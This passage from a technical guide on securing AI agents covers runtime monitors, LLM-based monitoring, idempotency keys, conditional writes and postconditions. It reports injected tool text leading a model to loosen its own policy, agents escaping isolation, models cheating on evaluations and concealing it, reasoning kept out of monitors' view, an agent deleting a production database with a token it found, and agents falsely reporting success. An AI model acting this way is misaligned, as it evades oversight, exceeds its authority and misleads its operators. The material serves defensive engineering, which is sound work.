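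### When the governed model writes its own policy

In several of these experiments, the same model wrote the rules and then acted under them. If it misreads a clause, it may write a rule that allows the wrong action and then attempt that action. An attacker can make this worse by influencing the model while it writes the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raised this objection to an earlier version of Progent, in which hostile text in a tool's result could lead the model to relax its own restrictions.

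The current version has a partial remedy. The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it reads any outside text. A solver then compares each proposed update with the existing policy. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

An update that would allow even one new call needs a person's approval. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of updates needed it. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It prevents updates from expanding the policy unnoticed, but it doesn't make the first policy correct, and it offers little protection if the person approves everything.

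Progent also lets an organisation set fixed rules that no task policy can override. The shop could put its refund policy among these rules, in a file that only a manager can change, and let the model write only the narrower limits for each customer's case. A mistake by the model could then block a valid refund, but it could not extend the 30 days or remove the need for a manager's approval.

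## What a monitor can enforce by watching a run

A gate can check a single refund call against a 30-day limit. Other rules concern a series of actions, such as a ban on emailing outsiders after reading salary data, or a requirement that every refund request get an answer. Enforcing these rules requires a *runtime monitor*, a program that watches an agent's run and can stop or change it. Some rules can't be enforced by any such monitor, and computer scientists worked out which ones long before agents were built on language models.

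### Rules with a definite point of violation

A *run* is the sequence of actions a program takes. It may end or go on forever, as with a service that never shuts down. The simplest monitor receives the actions one at a time and, before each takes effect, either allows it or stops the run.

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what such a monitor can enforce. The class includes firewalls and the reference monitor from Anderson's 1972 report. Because the monitor has only the steps so far, three things follow:

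1. It must judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs the program might have had.
2. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor can't count on a later action to put things right, because the program might halt first.
3. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a *safety property*. Informally, it requires that nothing bad ever happens. More exactly, every run that violates the rule does so after a finite number of steps, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. Schneider proved that safety properties are the only rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is stop a run.

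"No external message after reading salary data" is a safety property, and its monitor needs only two states. It starts in "not read", where it permits everything, and switches at the first salary lookup to "read", where it blocks all external messages. In the calendar example, this monitor would have blocked the email containing the salary without tracing the instruction to an invitation. It would also have blocked a meeting summary that the user wanted to send to a client, if the assistant had looked up the salary first. The monitor works only if it checks every route by which the agent can send an external message.

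Agent systems usually refuse a call and let the agent try something else, rather than end the run. Schneider also considered this variation and found that monitors that can either notify a program or stop it cannot enforce any more rules than monitors that can only stop it.

Monitors running together enforce all their rules, so the shop could put the salary rule in the harness and the refund cap in the gateway, and write each separately. A monitor can also be stricter than its rule requires without breaking the rule. Even a monitor that stops every action satisfies any safety property, so a proof of safety doesn't show that the agent can still do its job.

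### Rules about what must eventually happen

Suppose a shop's rule is that every refund request is eventually answered, and a customer who asked for a refund on Monday has heard nothing by Friday. An answer on Saturday, or even next year, would still satisfy the rule, so a monitor can never report a violation.

This is a *liveness property*, a rule that something must eventually happen. Any finite run can still continue in a way that satisfies the rule. A monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce the rule, because a stopped agent cannot answer anyone. Schneider gives a similar example of a seller who has taken a customer's payment. The monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it.

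Adding a three-day deadline to the rule "Answer every request" makes it a safety property, because the rule then fails at a definite moment. A monitor with a clock can detect the failure but can't prevent it by stopping the agent, because the deadline will still pass. Schneider used a similar time limit to show that monitors cannot enforce some safety properties.

A monitor can, however, enforce a limit counted in the agent's own steps. If the agent must answer within 20 steps, the monitor can halt it before it takes a twentieth step without answering. The run then never breaks the rule, though the customer still has no answer.

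### Monitors that hold back or add actions

To get the customer an answer, the monitor must be able to do more than stop things. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. Such monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, where enforcement requires that the resulting run always obey the rule and that the monitor leave unchanged any run that already obeyed it.

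The main technique is to hold actions back. Suppose the shop requires a logged reason for every refund but lets the agent write it afterwards. A refund without a reason breaks the rule, but the agent can repair the violation by adding the reason later, so the rule is not a safety property. The monitor can hold the refund, let the agent continue as if it had gone through, and release the refund and the reason together once the agent supplies the reason. If the agent never does, the refund is not issued. Databases do the same when they apply a group of changes together or not at all.

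This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*, where an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to a point at which everything so far obeys the rule. "Every resource that a program opens is eventually closed" is not a renewal property if there are several resources, because a program might close each one in turn but always have another open. The shop's promise to answer every request isn't one either. With a steady stream of customers, there may never be a moment when all of them have their answers, and a monitor waiting for that moment would wait forever.

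Adding actions is more useful for the shop, once it has set a deadline. A monitor with its own clock could forward any request still unanswered after two days to a clerk and tell the customer it has done so. That can guarantee some reply by the third day, though not a refund.

A monitor can't hold back some actions while it decides whether to allow them. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it can't withhold an email until the program receives a reply, because the reply depends on the email being sent. If the agent needs the payment company's reference number for its next step, the monitor can't hold the refund and still supply a genuine number. It also can't insert an action that it lacks the credentials to perform.

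### Secrecy depends on other possible runs

Schneider's first condition, that the monitor judge each run by itself, rules out enforcing secrecy in the strict sense. Suppose an assistant looks up its user's salary and then writes to a recruiter that she isn't interested in the job. The message doesn't state her salary, but if the assistant would have accepted an interview had she earned less, the recruiter has learned something about what she earns.

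Whether the message leaks anything depends on what the assistant would have written if the file had contained a different salary, which a monitor can't see by watching this run. The monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that guarantees secrecy, such as the ban on all external messages after a salary lookup. Such a rule also blocks messages that reveal nothing.

Software that analyses a program's text before the program runs can consider all its possible runs, so Schneider's result doesn't apply to it. An ordinary agent has no program text to analyse in advance, because the model chooses each step as it goes. CaMeL's planner writes a program before it runs, so this kind of analysis is possible there in principle.

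### Using a model as the monitor

So far, the bad step has been easy to recognise because a salary lookup has its own tool name. It is much harder to write code that recognises a message that bullies a customer into withdrawing her complaint. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say it is now common to use a language model as the monitor. This model reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

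The limits on what a monitor can enforce still apply when the monitor is a model. The model may predict the agent's next step well, but it can't guarantee that the prediction is right. It also makes mistakes about steps it has already received, and running it on every call takes time and money.

Many designs therefore use a model only when simpler checks are inconclusive. *SafeHarness*, which Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, published in April, builds several defences into the harness. It filters incoming text, limits which tools the agent may use, and saves the state of the environment every three steps. Its monitor reviews each proposed call in up to three tiers:

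1. Fixed rules give the call a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the tool, its arguments and any file paths. A score below 0.3 normally lets the call through, and 0.7 or more blocks it. Deleting a database scores 0.95.
2. For scores in between, a separate model receives the call and the agent's recent reasoning, and answers "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain".
3. If the answer is "uncertain", the model considers whether the user's request or an injected instruction probably caused the call. If it decides on injection, SafeHarness blocks the call, restores the last saved state and withdraws the most dangerous tools.

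The tiers also respond to recent history. If more than 30% of the last 20 actions triggered a defence, all further calls go to the model, even those with low scores. After five safe steps in a row, SafeHarness starts to relax its restrictions.

Lin and colleagues tested it on 200 tasks from a safety benchmark, each run once without an attack and once under each of five kinds of attack. They compared it with no defence and with a safety policy in the agent's instructions, among others. These are the results for three agent designs running DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning:

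| Agent design | Defence | Unsafe behaviour | Usable response | Usable and safe, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 51.2% | 95.3% | 45.6% |
| | Instructions | 40.7% | 94.7% | 55.7% |
| | SafeHarness | 28.7% | 94.3% | 67.5% |
| Agent with a critic | None | 45.0% | 86.5% | 48.1% |
| | Instructions | 31.9% | 91.8% | 62.3% |
| | SafeHarness | 26.3% | 77.9% | 59.4% |
| Agent that saves skills | None | 62.0% | 95.3% | 33.9% |
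| | Instructions | 54.2% | 95.3% | 41.9% |
| | SafeHarness | 39.2% | 95.1% | 56.5% |

SafeHarness reduced unsafe behaviour by 19 to 23 percentage points (the 38% in the paper's abstract is a relative reduction). Two simpler defences, which filtered text or audited the agent's reasoning but could not limit its tools, reduced it by only 3 to 5 points. This is good evidence for combining a monitor with other controls, but more than a quarter of the SafeHarness runs with a usable response were still unsafe. The share rose to 56% for the agent that saves skills when false entries were planted in the conversation history.

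Usable responses dropped mainly for the agent with a critic, a second model that reviews each proposed action. Under attack, its rate of usable responses fell by 8.6 points. Lin and colleagues attribute this to blocked unsafe completions rather than lost ability, but their scale counts a correct refusal as a usable response, so the drop looks like a real loss. Without any attack, the rate fell further, from 81.5% to 69.5%. Under attack, this agent gave more responses that were both usable and safe with the written policy alone than with SafeHarness.

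Lin and colleagues did not measure delay or expense, and their results do not include a false-alarm rate. SafeHarness blocked 174 actions in the single agent's 200 attack-free runs, but many of those blocks were probably right, since the correct response to 63% of the full benchmark's tasks is to refuse. The tools were simulated, and restoring saved files would not recall an email sent with a real tool. GPT-4o-mini was the judge inside SafeHarness and also graded the results, so both checks could miss a harm that the model fails to recognise.

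### Most alarms are wrong when harm is rare

The missing false-alarm rate matters because nearly all of a working agent's calls are harmless. Suppose the shop's agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor detects 95% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. This sounds accurate, but it produces:

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct alarms, on average
- 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 false alarms

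Only about 9% of the alarms are right. In general, if *p* is the share of calls that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Catching more harmful calls hardly changes the share of alarms that are correct. A monitor that caught all 10 would raise the average number of correct alarms from 9.5 to 10, and the 100 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms, so roughly half of all alarms would be correct.

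Anthropic reported a 0.4% false-alarm rate and an 83% detection rate for Claude Code's auto mode. At those rates, the same 10,000 calls would produce about 8 correct alarms and 40 false ones. These counts are rough, because Anthropic measured the two rates on separate sets of actions and the shop's calls would differ from both.

False alarms also accumulate over a task. If each harmless call has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, an agent that makes 20 such calls has an 18% chance of at least one. Adding monitors raises the rate per call when any of them can stop a call. Three independent monitors, each with a 1% rate, would wrongly stop almost 3% of harmless calls.

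The calculation also shows why tiers are appealing. Suppose fixed rules pick out 500 of the 10,000 calls, including all 10 harmful ones, and the model reviews only those. With the same error rates, it raises about 5 false alarms instead of 100, and two thirds of its alarms are correct. In practice, the model's error rate would probably be higher on these calls, since the rules have already removed the easy ones. The rules would also miss some harmful calls. If they send only 8 of the 10 to the model, the system catches 7.6 on average.

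During an attack, the same monitor's alarms are much more reliable. If an attacker takes over the agent and 1,000 of its 10,000 calls are harmful, the monitor raises 950 correct alarms and 90 false ones. A sudden cluster of alarms is therefore a better reason to restrict an agent than a single alarm. This supports SafeHarness's use of the last 20 actions.

### Whether to block or review

If the monitor automatically blocks every flagged call, it stops about 9.5 harmful calls on average and 100 legitimate ones. At these rates, blocking is worthwhile only if a harmful call costs more than about 10.5 times as much as a wrongly blocked one. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $40, and refusing a genuine one costs $10 in clerks' time and lost goodwill. Blocking would then save about $380 and cost about $1,000. If each harmful call instead sent the customer list to a stranger and cost the shop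 $5,000, blocking would save about $47,500.

For refunds, the shop could have a clerk review the flagged calls. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a control server that supports this. Its policies can use the session's history to decide whether to allow a call, deny it or send it for review. For example, a policy could deny an external message after a salary lookup and send a doubtful refund to a clerk. The paper reports no measurements of how well the server works.

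Reviewing the 109 alarms at three minutes each would take a clerk about five and a half hours. The monitor could hold each refund in the meantime, since a customer can usually wait a day for her money. But a clerk who finds that ten out of eleven alarms are false may start approving every flagged call. If the clerk recognises only half of the harmful calls that the monitor flags, the system's detection rate falls from 95% to 47.5%. Anthropic's paid testers caught far fewer than half of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve, so the shop should measure its clerks' performance before relying on it.

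Automatic blocking still makes sense for the salary rule, because fixed code can check it exactly and a leaked salary cannot be taken back. A model's suspicion is a weaker reason to block a call outright, unless the possible harm is very large.

Blocking also makes a monitor harder to evaluate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that blocking limits what developers can learn about how a model would have acted, that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that rare failures may take a long time to detect. The shop would need about 20,000 calls to encounter 20 harmful ones. Clerks could review a random sample of blocked and allowed calls to estimate how often the monitor blocks harmless calls and allows harmful ones, though they would need a large sample of allowed calls to find even one miss.

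### How developers rate their monitors

The agents that broke out of isolation in OpenAI's July 2026 tests went on to breach the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI concludes that its current monitor, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier. This is an estimate made after the event, since the monitor wasn't running at the time. But a day's warning would have given people time to investigate, even if the monitor also raised false alarms.

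A model's written reasoning is not always informative. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated in some of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI monitored the runs with a model and manual review. Some models wrote hardly any reasoning for the step where they cheated. When asked afterwards, the models admitted the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time.

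In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that as models improve, they may do more of their problem-solving without writing it out, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is therefore putting more effort into monitors that examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Lindsey describes improving, evaluating and deploying these monitors as increasingly urgent.

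Such monitors may already work well for the narrower task of catching reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended work. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that small detectors trained on activations can catch it efficiently. But Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and a detector for one kind of misbehaviour may not work for another.

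AISI uses monitoring in addition to fixed limits. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI made before resuming them: real-time monitoring, tighter controls on internet access and a review of how it designs the tests. If the monitor misses a harmful action, the internet controls may still stop it.

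## Checks in the service that carries out the action

A monitor receives an agent's actions but lacks the records that some rules depend on. The service that carries out an action usually has those records, and it receives the request whichever path the agent used. At the shop, the refund service and the payment company can together determine whether this customer is allowed a refund for this order, whether the order has changed since the agent read it, and whether the shop has already paid the claim.

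### Permission to use a function, and permission over one record

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for programmers, distinguishes two kinds of permission. Function-level authorization determines whether a caller may use an operation at all, such as issuing refunds, and object-level authorization determines whether the caller may use it on a particular record. OWASP's 2019 list of security risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call a service, ranked broken object-level authorization first and broken function-level authorization fifth.

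OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* gives the example of a bank's web address that ends in "acct_id=901". A customer changes the number to 523. If the bank checks only that she has logged in and may view transactions, she sees another customer's transactions. OWASP advises checking on every request that the user may access the specific object, because making the numbers hard to guess is not enough. The model that wrote 4471 for 4417 made the same kind of substitution by accident.

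Hiding tools by role settles only the function-level question, because a role such as "refund agent" contains nothing about individual orders. The shop's rule that customers may get refunds only on their own orders is an object-level one, and the refund service can build it into its lookup:

```
SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE order_number = 4471
  AND customer = (the customer who logged in)
```

This finds no order, so there is nothing to refund.

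A gateway would need a separate rule like this for every kind of record behind it, and it can't get those rules from a standard description of the service. *OpenAPI Specification Extended Security Scheme* (2022) notes that the common format for describing APIs does not represent objects, whereas the running program does. NCC Group, a security consultancy, finds that middleware that checks permissions before a request reaches the application's code often lacks the context to decide about a specific object.

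The check's result depends on whose identity it uses. If a clerk runs the agent with their own authority, which covers refunds on any order, the refund for order 4471 passes. The service should then identify the customer from the case the clerk has open and check that the order belongs to that customer. No permission check would catch the mistake if the woman with the cracked kettle had placed both orders herself.

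### A refund that times out

Suppose the agent gets the order number right. The payment company sends the $40, but the connection drops before its reply arrives. The harness reports a timeout, and the model requests the refund again. The customer receives $80 for a $40 kettle, and the limit on the order's value doesn't prevent this because $80 is less than the $95 charge.

Saltzer and colleagues described this problem with duplicate requests in 1984. A network can discard the extra copy when it delivers a message twice. But when an application times out and repeats its request, the network treats the repeat as a new message, and only the application can recognise it as a duplicate. The application therefore needs its own check for duplicates, and that check can also remove the ones the network creates.

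A gateway that compares messages also has difficulty telling a repeated refund request from a new one. An exact comparison misses the repeat if the model rewords the reason for the refund. A looser comparison might block any second refund of the same amount on the same order, but that would also block a valid refund if a customer bought two identical mugs and both broke. The shop's record of returns distinguishes these cases.

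The usual solution is an *idempotency key*, a label that the sender attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. The service stores the key with the outcome. If the key comes back, the service returns the stored outcome instead of acting again. For the kettle, it could work like this:

1. The customer reports the damage, and the shop's application opens return R1 for one item on order 4417.
2. The refund service requests a $40 refund with the key "4417-R1".
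3. The payment company pays and stores the key, but its reply gets lost.
4. The model tries again. The refund service builds the key from the return, so the key is the same even if the model has changed the wording.
5. The payment company finds the key and sends back the result of the first refund. No more money moves.

The order number alone would make a poor key. If the $55 toaster on the same order broke next month, its refund would fail, because Stripe rejects a repeated key when the other details have changed. Refunding the two mugs separately would be worse, because the second refund would match the first exactly and the payment company would report success without paying it.

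*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds its keys from the agent, the type of action, the contents of the request and the time, rounded to a fixed period, so it needs no knowledge of returns. But if the software recalculates the key for each retry, a reworded reason or a new period produces a new key, and the customer gets paid twice. Separate reports of two identical mugs within one period would also share a key.

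### Why looking before retrying is not enough

An agent without a key could look up the payment before retrying. This works if the first request has already finished, but not if it is still on its way. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that the agent can't solve this problem with lookups, however many it makes.

When an agent's refund request times out, the request may have been lost or may still arrive later. Until it arrives, the agent can't tell which, because every lookup shows no refund in either case. If the request was lost, the agent can finish the job only by sending another, so a method that always finishes must send another at some point. It will therefore also send another when the first request is merely late.

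Let *T* be the longest the method takes to finish when the request was lost, and *λ* the delay before a new payment shows up in lookups. If the original request takes effect more than *T* + *λ* after the timeout, the method is certain to pay twice. If *T* is ten minutes and *λ* is two, this happens whenever the request takes effect more than twelve minutes after the timeout. The agent could safely wait and then look up the payment if it knew the longest possible delay, but few services publish that figure.

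Li also tested nine models and three production harnesses on six simulated services with twelve kinds of fault, and compared 25,930 runs with a record of what had happened. When a service had acted but its reply was lost, leading models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. They duplicated it in 56% of runs when the request was still in flight, and in 74% when the network delivered the request twice. These results show that a more careful model can't make up for a missing key. Li introduced the faults deliberately, so the rates don't indicate how often a real shop would pay twice.

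When Li let every write accept a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In each remaining case, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when it retried. The shop can avoid both errors by having its refund service attach the key. When software attached the key, 99% of Li's runs carried out each action exactly as often as required. The shop also can't rely on the agent to report a double payment, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

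### Acting on records that have changed

A record can also change while the agent is deciding what to do. Suppose the agent reads at 10:00 that a clerk has approved return R1. Twenty seconds later, the clerk finds that the kettle came back undamaged and withdraws the approval. The agent requests the refund at 10:01, relying on a *stale read*. Ordinary programs have this problem too, but *Position (2026)*, which argues for better concurrency control in agent systems, notes that a database transaction takes microseconds, while a model takes seconds or minutes to respond.

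The service can prevent the mistake with a *conditional write*, which changes a record only if a stated condition still holds. The database checks the condition and makes the change as one step, so nothing can happen in between:

```
UPDATE returns SET status = 'paying'
WHERE id = 'R1' AND status = 'approved'
```

If the clerk has withdrawn the approval, the update changes nothing and the service doesn't pay. If the update succeeds, the service sends the refund with its key. If the service crashes at that point, the return stays marked "paying", and the service can safely send the refund again with the same key, as long as the payment company still has the key on file.

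The service could instead require that the record's version number has not changed. This condition is easier to write because nobody has to list which parts of the record matter. It also prevents one agent from silently overwriting another's work, which happened in all 20 of the *S-Bus* (2026) trials where four agents wrote to one shared entry without such a check. But it blocks a refund whenever anything in the record changes, even if a clerk has only added a note.

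Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. They tested 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, on the PostgreSQL database. A second program changed the data just before the write. Some changes made the operation unsafe, and others were harmless.

- A program that read the record, checked it and then wrote in a separate step made unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same as with no check at all. The experiment forced the change into the gap between check and write, which would happen much less often in ordinary use.
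- The version check allowed no unsafe writes but blocked 80% of the operations in trials with harmless changes.
- A check of the conditions that made the operation safe allowed no unsafe writes under the tested conditions and blocked none of those harmless cases.

The last check looks best, but it covers only the conditions someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and the check stopped none of them. A version check is the better choice when a mistake would be serious and rereading the record takes little work.

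The version number should come from the software that read the record. When it came from the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, often put a different version in its proposal from the one it had received. Sometimes the record had just advanced to that version, so the check passed. When the check used the version recorded by the software, the same proposals led to no unsafe writes.

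An agent that works through somebody else's website can't combine its check with its action, because it can't stop the page from changing between the two. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) proposes checking the page again immediately before acting, which shortens that interval but doesn't eliminate it. Other agent-side defences have had modest results. On a set of 66 tasks, a combination of rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tools reduced the share of runs with this kind of flaw from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

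### Two purchases that break one budget

If a rule covers several records, the service needs to check more than the record being changed. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 or nothing, and agent B can spend $60,000 or nothing. Each agent has only local information, which shows that its purchase fits the budget, but the two purchases together would total $105,000.

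Database researchers call this *write skew*. A version check on each agent's purchase record would not prevent it, because the agents write to different records and neither record changes unexpectedly.

One remedy is a *transaction*, a group of reads and writes that the database applies completely or not at all. Each purchase becomes a transaction that adds up the spending so far, confirms that enough money is left and records the new purchase. The transactions must also be *serializable*, meaning that their result could have come from running them one after another. Suppose A's and B's transactions both read a total of zero and both record a purchase. That could not happen if they ran one after another, because the second would have read the first one's purchase. The database therefore cancels one of them, say B's. When B's transaction runs again, it finds $45,000 spent and $55,000 left,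 and refuses the $60,000 purchase.

It is often simpler to keep the running total in one record, so that an ordinary conditional write is enough:

```
UPDATE budget SET spent = spent + 60000
WHERE spent + 60000 <= 100000
```

In Sterling's own design, agents can only propose changes to the state. A single component, the meta-agent, decides on each proposal. It has access to the whole state, and nothing else may change it. Despite its name, the meta-agent runs ordinary code that checks each proposal against a list of *invariants*, conditions that must always hold. If A's proposal comes first, the meta-agent approves it, updates the total, and refuses B's. It logs a reason for every refusal. Sterling proves that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose, even if an attacker controls them.

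The proof covers only spending that goes through the meta-agent. If B also has a company credit card, the real total can still exceed the budget. And if someone enters the budget as $1,000,000, the meta-agent will enforce that amount. Neither the database's methods nor Sterling's determine which purchase matters more. In these examples A gets the money because it came first, so a manager who prefers B's purchase has to set that priority separately.

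Dividing the budget in advance would avoid the conflict without coordination, but neither agent could use money the other didn't need. With $45,000 reserved for A, B could not make its $60,000 purchase even if A bought nothing. *CoAgent* (2026) similarly points out that dividing files and records among agents requires knowing beforehand what each agent will change.

Locking the budget while the model decides would also be safe, but every other agent would have to wait. The transaction should start only after the model has decided, which keeps it very short. It protects only the facts it reads itself, so if B's purchase also depends on a supplier's quote that the model read ten minutes ago, the transaction has to check that the quote is still valid.

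### A production database deleted with a valid token

Permission checks, keys and transactions can all work correctly and still let through a valid request that nobody wanted. On April 24, 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane writes that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, it ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent one request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion removed the production database and the backups stored with it, so PocketOS had to restore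 a three-month-old copy. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings.

Crane wrote this before Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also keeps off-site backups in case of disaster. Customers who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deleting one through the API took effect immediately.

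Several layers could have changed the outcome:

| Layer | Check that would have helped | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | None that anything enforced | They told the agent not to guess, and not to run destructive git commands unasked |
| Harness and sandbox | Hide the token's file, or block Railway's address | The agent read the file and reached the API |
| Credential | A token limited to the staging environment | The token covered the whole account |
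| Railway's API | Delay every deletion | The API deleted the volume at once |
| Backups | A copy that the same request cannot delete | The off-site copy survived |

An object-level permission check would have passed, because the token had authority over the volume. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that they could be limited to one project or environment, but admits that the process for creating them did not make this obvious. Crane had created PocketOS's token to manage web domains. The limits Abdelwahab describes do not restrict which operations a token can perform, so a token for production domains could presumably still have deleted production data.

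A sandbox or a staging token would have prevented this deletion. The delay in the API seems the most valuable single change, though, because it protects every customer, no matter who calls the API or how anyone has configured their systems. People need this protection as well as agents. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer reported on Railway's support forum, in a thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, that they had deleted the wrong production volume. A Railway employee replied that the API's delete command was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups.

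### Making actions reversible

Delayed deletion works only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends and the agent can't end the delay early. A token that can delete a volume should therefore not also be able to empty the trash. The delay doesn't keep the business running while the data is unavailable, and it doesn't protect against an agent that overwrites records with wrong values.

A separate backup can restore the overwritten records if it includes a copy from before the mistake. It should be in another account, under a credential that no agent can reach, and the company should practise restoring it. Crane complained that one action could destroy both the data and its backups because they were on the same volume.

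*Staged changes* can be reviewed before they take effect. Railway, for example, can collect changes to a project and show the differences, and it applies none of them until someone deploys them. This controls the agent only if the agent lacks permission to deploy. It also depends on a person reading the differences carefully, which people have not done reliably when approving agents' commands.

The shop can do something similar with refunds, which are hard to recover once paid. If the refund service holds each refund for an hour before sending it to the payment company, a clerk can cancel it during that hour, and few customers will mind the wait.

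### When the service receives only a credential

One objection to relying on services for these checks is that they often have too little information. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API handled the agent's request like one from any deployment script. It received a valid token and a volume number, but no information about the task.

Many of the checks don't need that information, however. A key prevents a second refund, and a delay allows a deletion to be undone, whoever sent the request. Object-level permission does require an identity, which the designer can often supply. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends carrying out each action in the downstream system as the specific user the agent is working for, with as few privileges as possible. It warns against connecting through one powerful account with access to everybody's files. SC Media reports that excessive agency rose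 from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list. Even with the user's identity, Railway could not have determined that a staging task gave the agent no reason to delete that volume. That check requires information about the task, which the harness has.

The shop can't rewrite the payment company's software, but it can use the features the company offers, and it can require support for idempotency keys when it chooses a supplier. Some web services also accept conditional writes, which use the If-Match header to make a change depend on the record's current version.

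If the outside service lacks a check, the shop can add it in a *wrapper*, its own program that checks requests before forwarding them. The shop's refund service is a wrapper. If it holds the only payment key, it can reliably enforce the rule about who placed an order, because the shop's own records show who did. It can't reliably check facts that only the outside service holds. For example, a clerk could issue a refund through the payment company's website just after the wrapper has looked for one, leaving the wrapper with outdated information.

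In Li's experiment, automatically retrying failed requests reduced the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%. Even an ideal wrapper with knowledge of every request still in flight reached only 87%, because it could not stop the network from delivering a request twice to a service that didn't accept keys. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes the remaining gap for its own wrapper as a small window, but it is small only if delays are short. In one of Li's tests, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, and even waiting an hour worked less well than using a key.

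Without a key, the designer has to choose between risking a repeated action and risking a missed one. If the shop doesn't know whether a refund went through, the wrapper should hold the retry and ask a clerk to check with the payment company the next day. The customer waits longer, but she doesn't get paid twice. If the shop doesn't know whether she received a warning that her new kettle might catch fire, it should send the warning again.

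## Verifying the finished task against the recorded state

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle asks for her $40 back and a courier to collect the kettle. The refund service pays $40 to the right card, once. The agent then asks the courier's server for available collection times, gets a list, and tells her that everything is arranged. The agent had permission for every call and every call succeeded, but it never booked a collection. The courier's reply was accurate but, like the ARPANET's delivery receipts, it didn't show that the request had been carried out.

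*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) shows that an agent can get its code to run without errors and still not finish the task. In simulated robot tasks with five ordered goals, 65 runs included code that failed with an error. In 62 of them the agent later got code to run without an error, but only three of those 62 runs completed all five goals.

### Writing the postcondition

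A *postcondition* is a statement about the world that must be true once an action or task is finished. For this case, the shop could write:

```
exactly one refund exists for return R1
and the payment company lists it as paid
and its amount is what the customer paid for the kettle
and it went to the card that paid for order 4417
and a collection is booked for return R1 at her address
and the agent issued no other refund during the case
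```

The shop's own program looks up each line in the payment records, the order records and the courier's bookings. It ignores the agent's closing message.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* defines a postcondition *C*(*S*′) over the state *S*′ that follows an action. It equals 1 if *S*′ contains every expected effect, complete and correct, and 0 otherwise. For recording an invoice, the check requires a row with the right invoice number and amount. Checking only that a row exists would accept a row that the service had only half written.

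That check takes the invoice number from the agent's own call, which is enough to catch a half-written row. But a check built the same way would pass the mistaken refund on order 4471, because it would find the $40 there. The shop's check starts from return R1, which the shop's application opened for order 4417, so it finds no refund on that order and fails. A task's postcondition has to come from the request, even if the postconditions for single actions come from the agent's calls.

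To find gaps in a draft, the shop could compare it with the ways agents have wrongly declared tasks complete. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, sorts them into five kinds:

- The agent left out part of the task, as with the courier.
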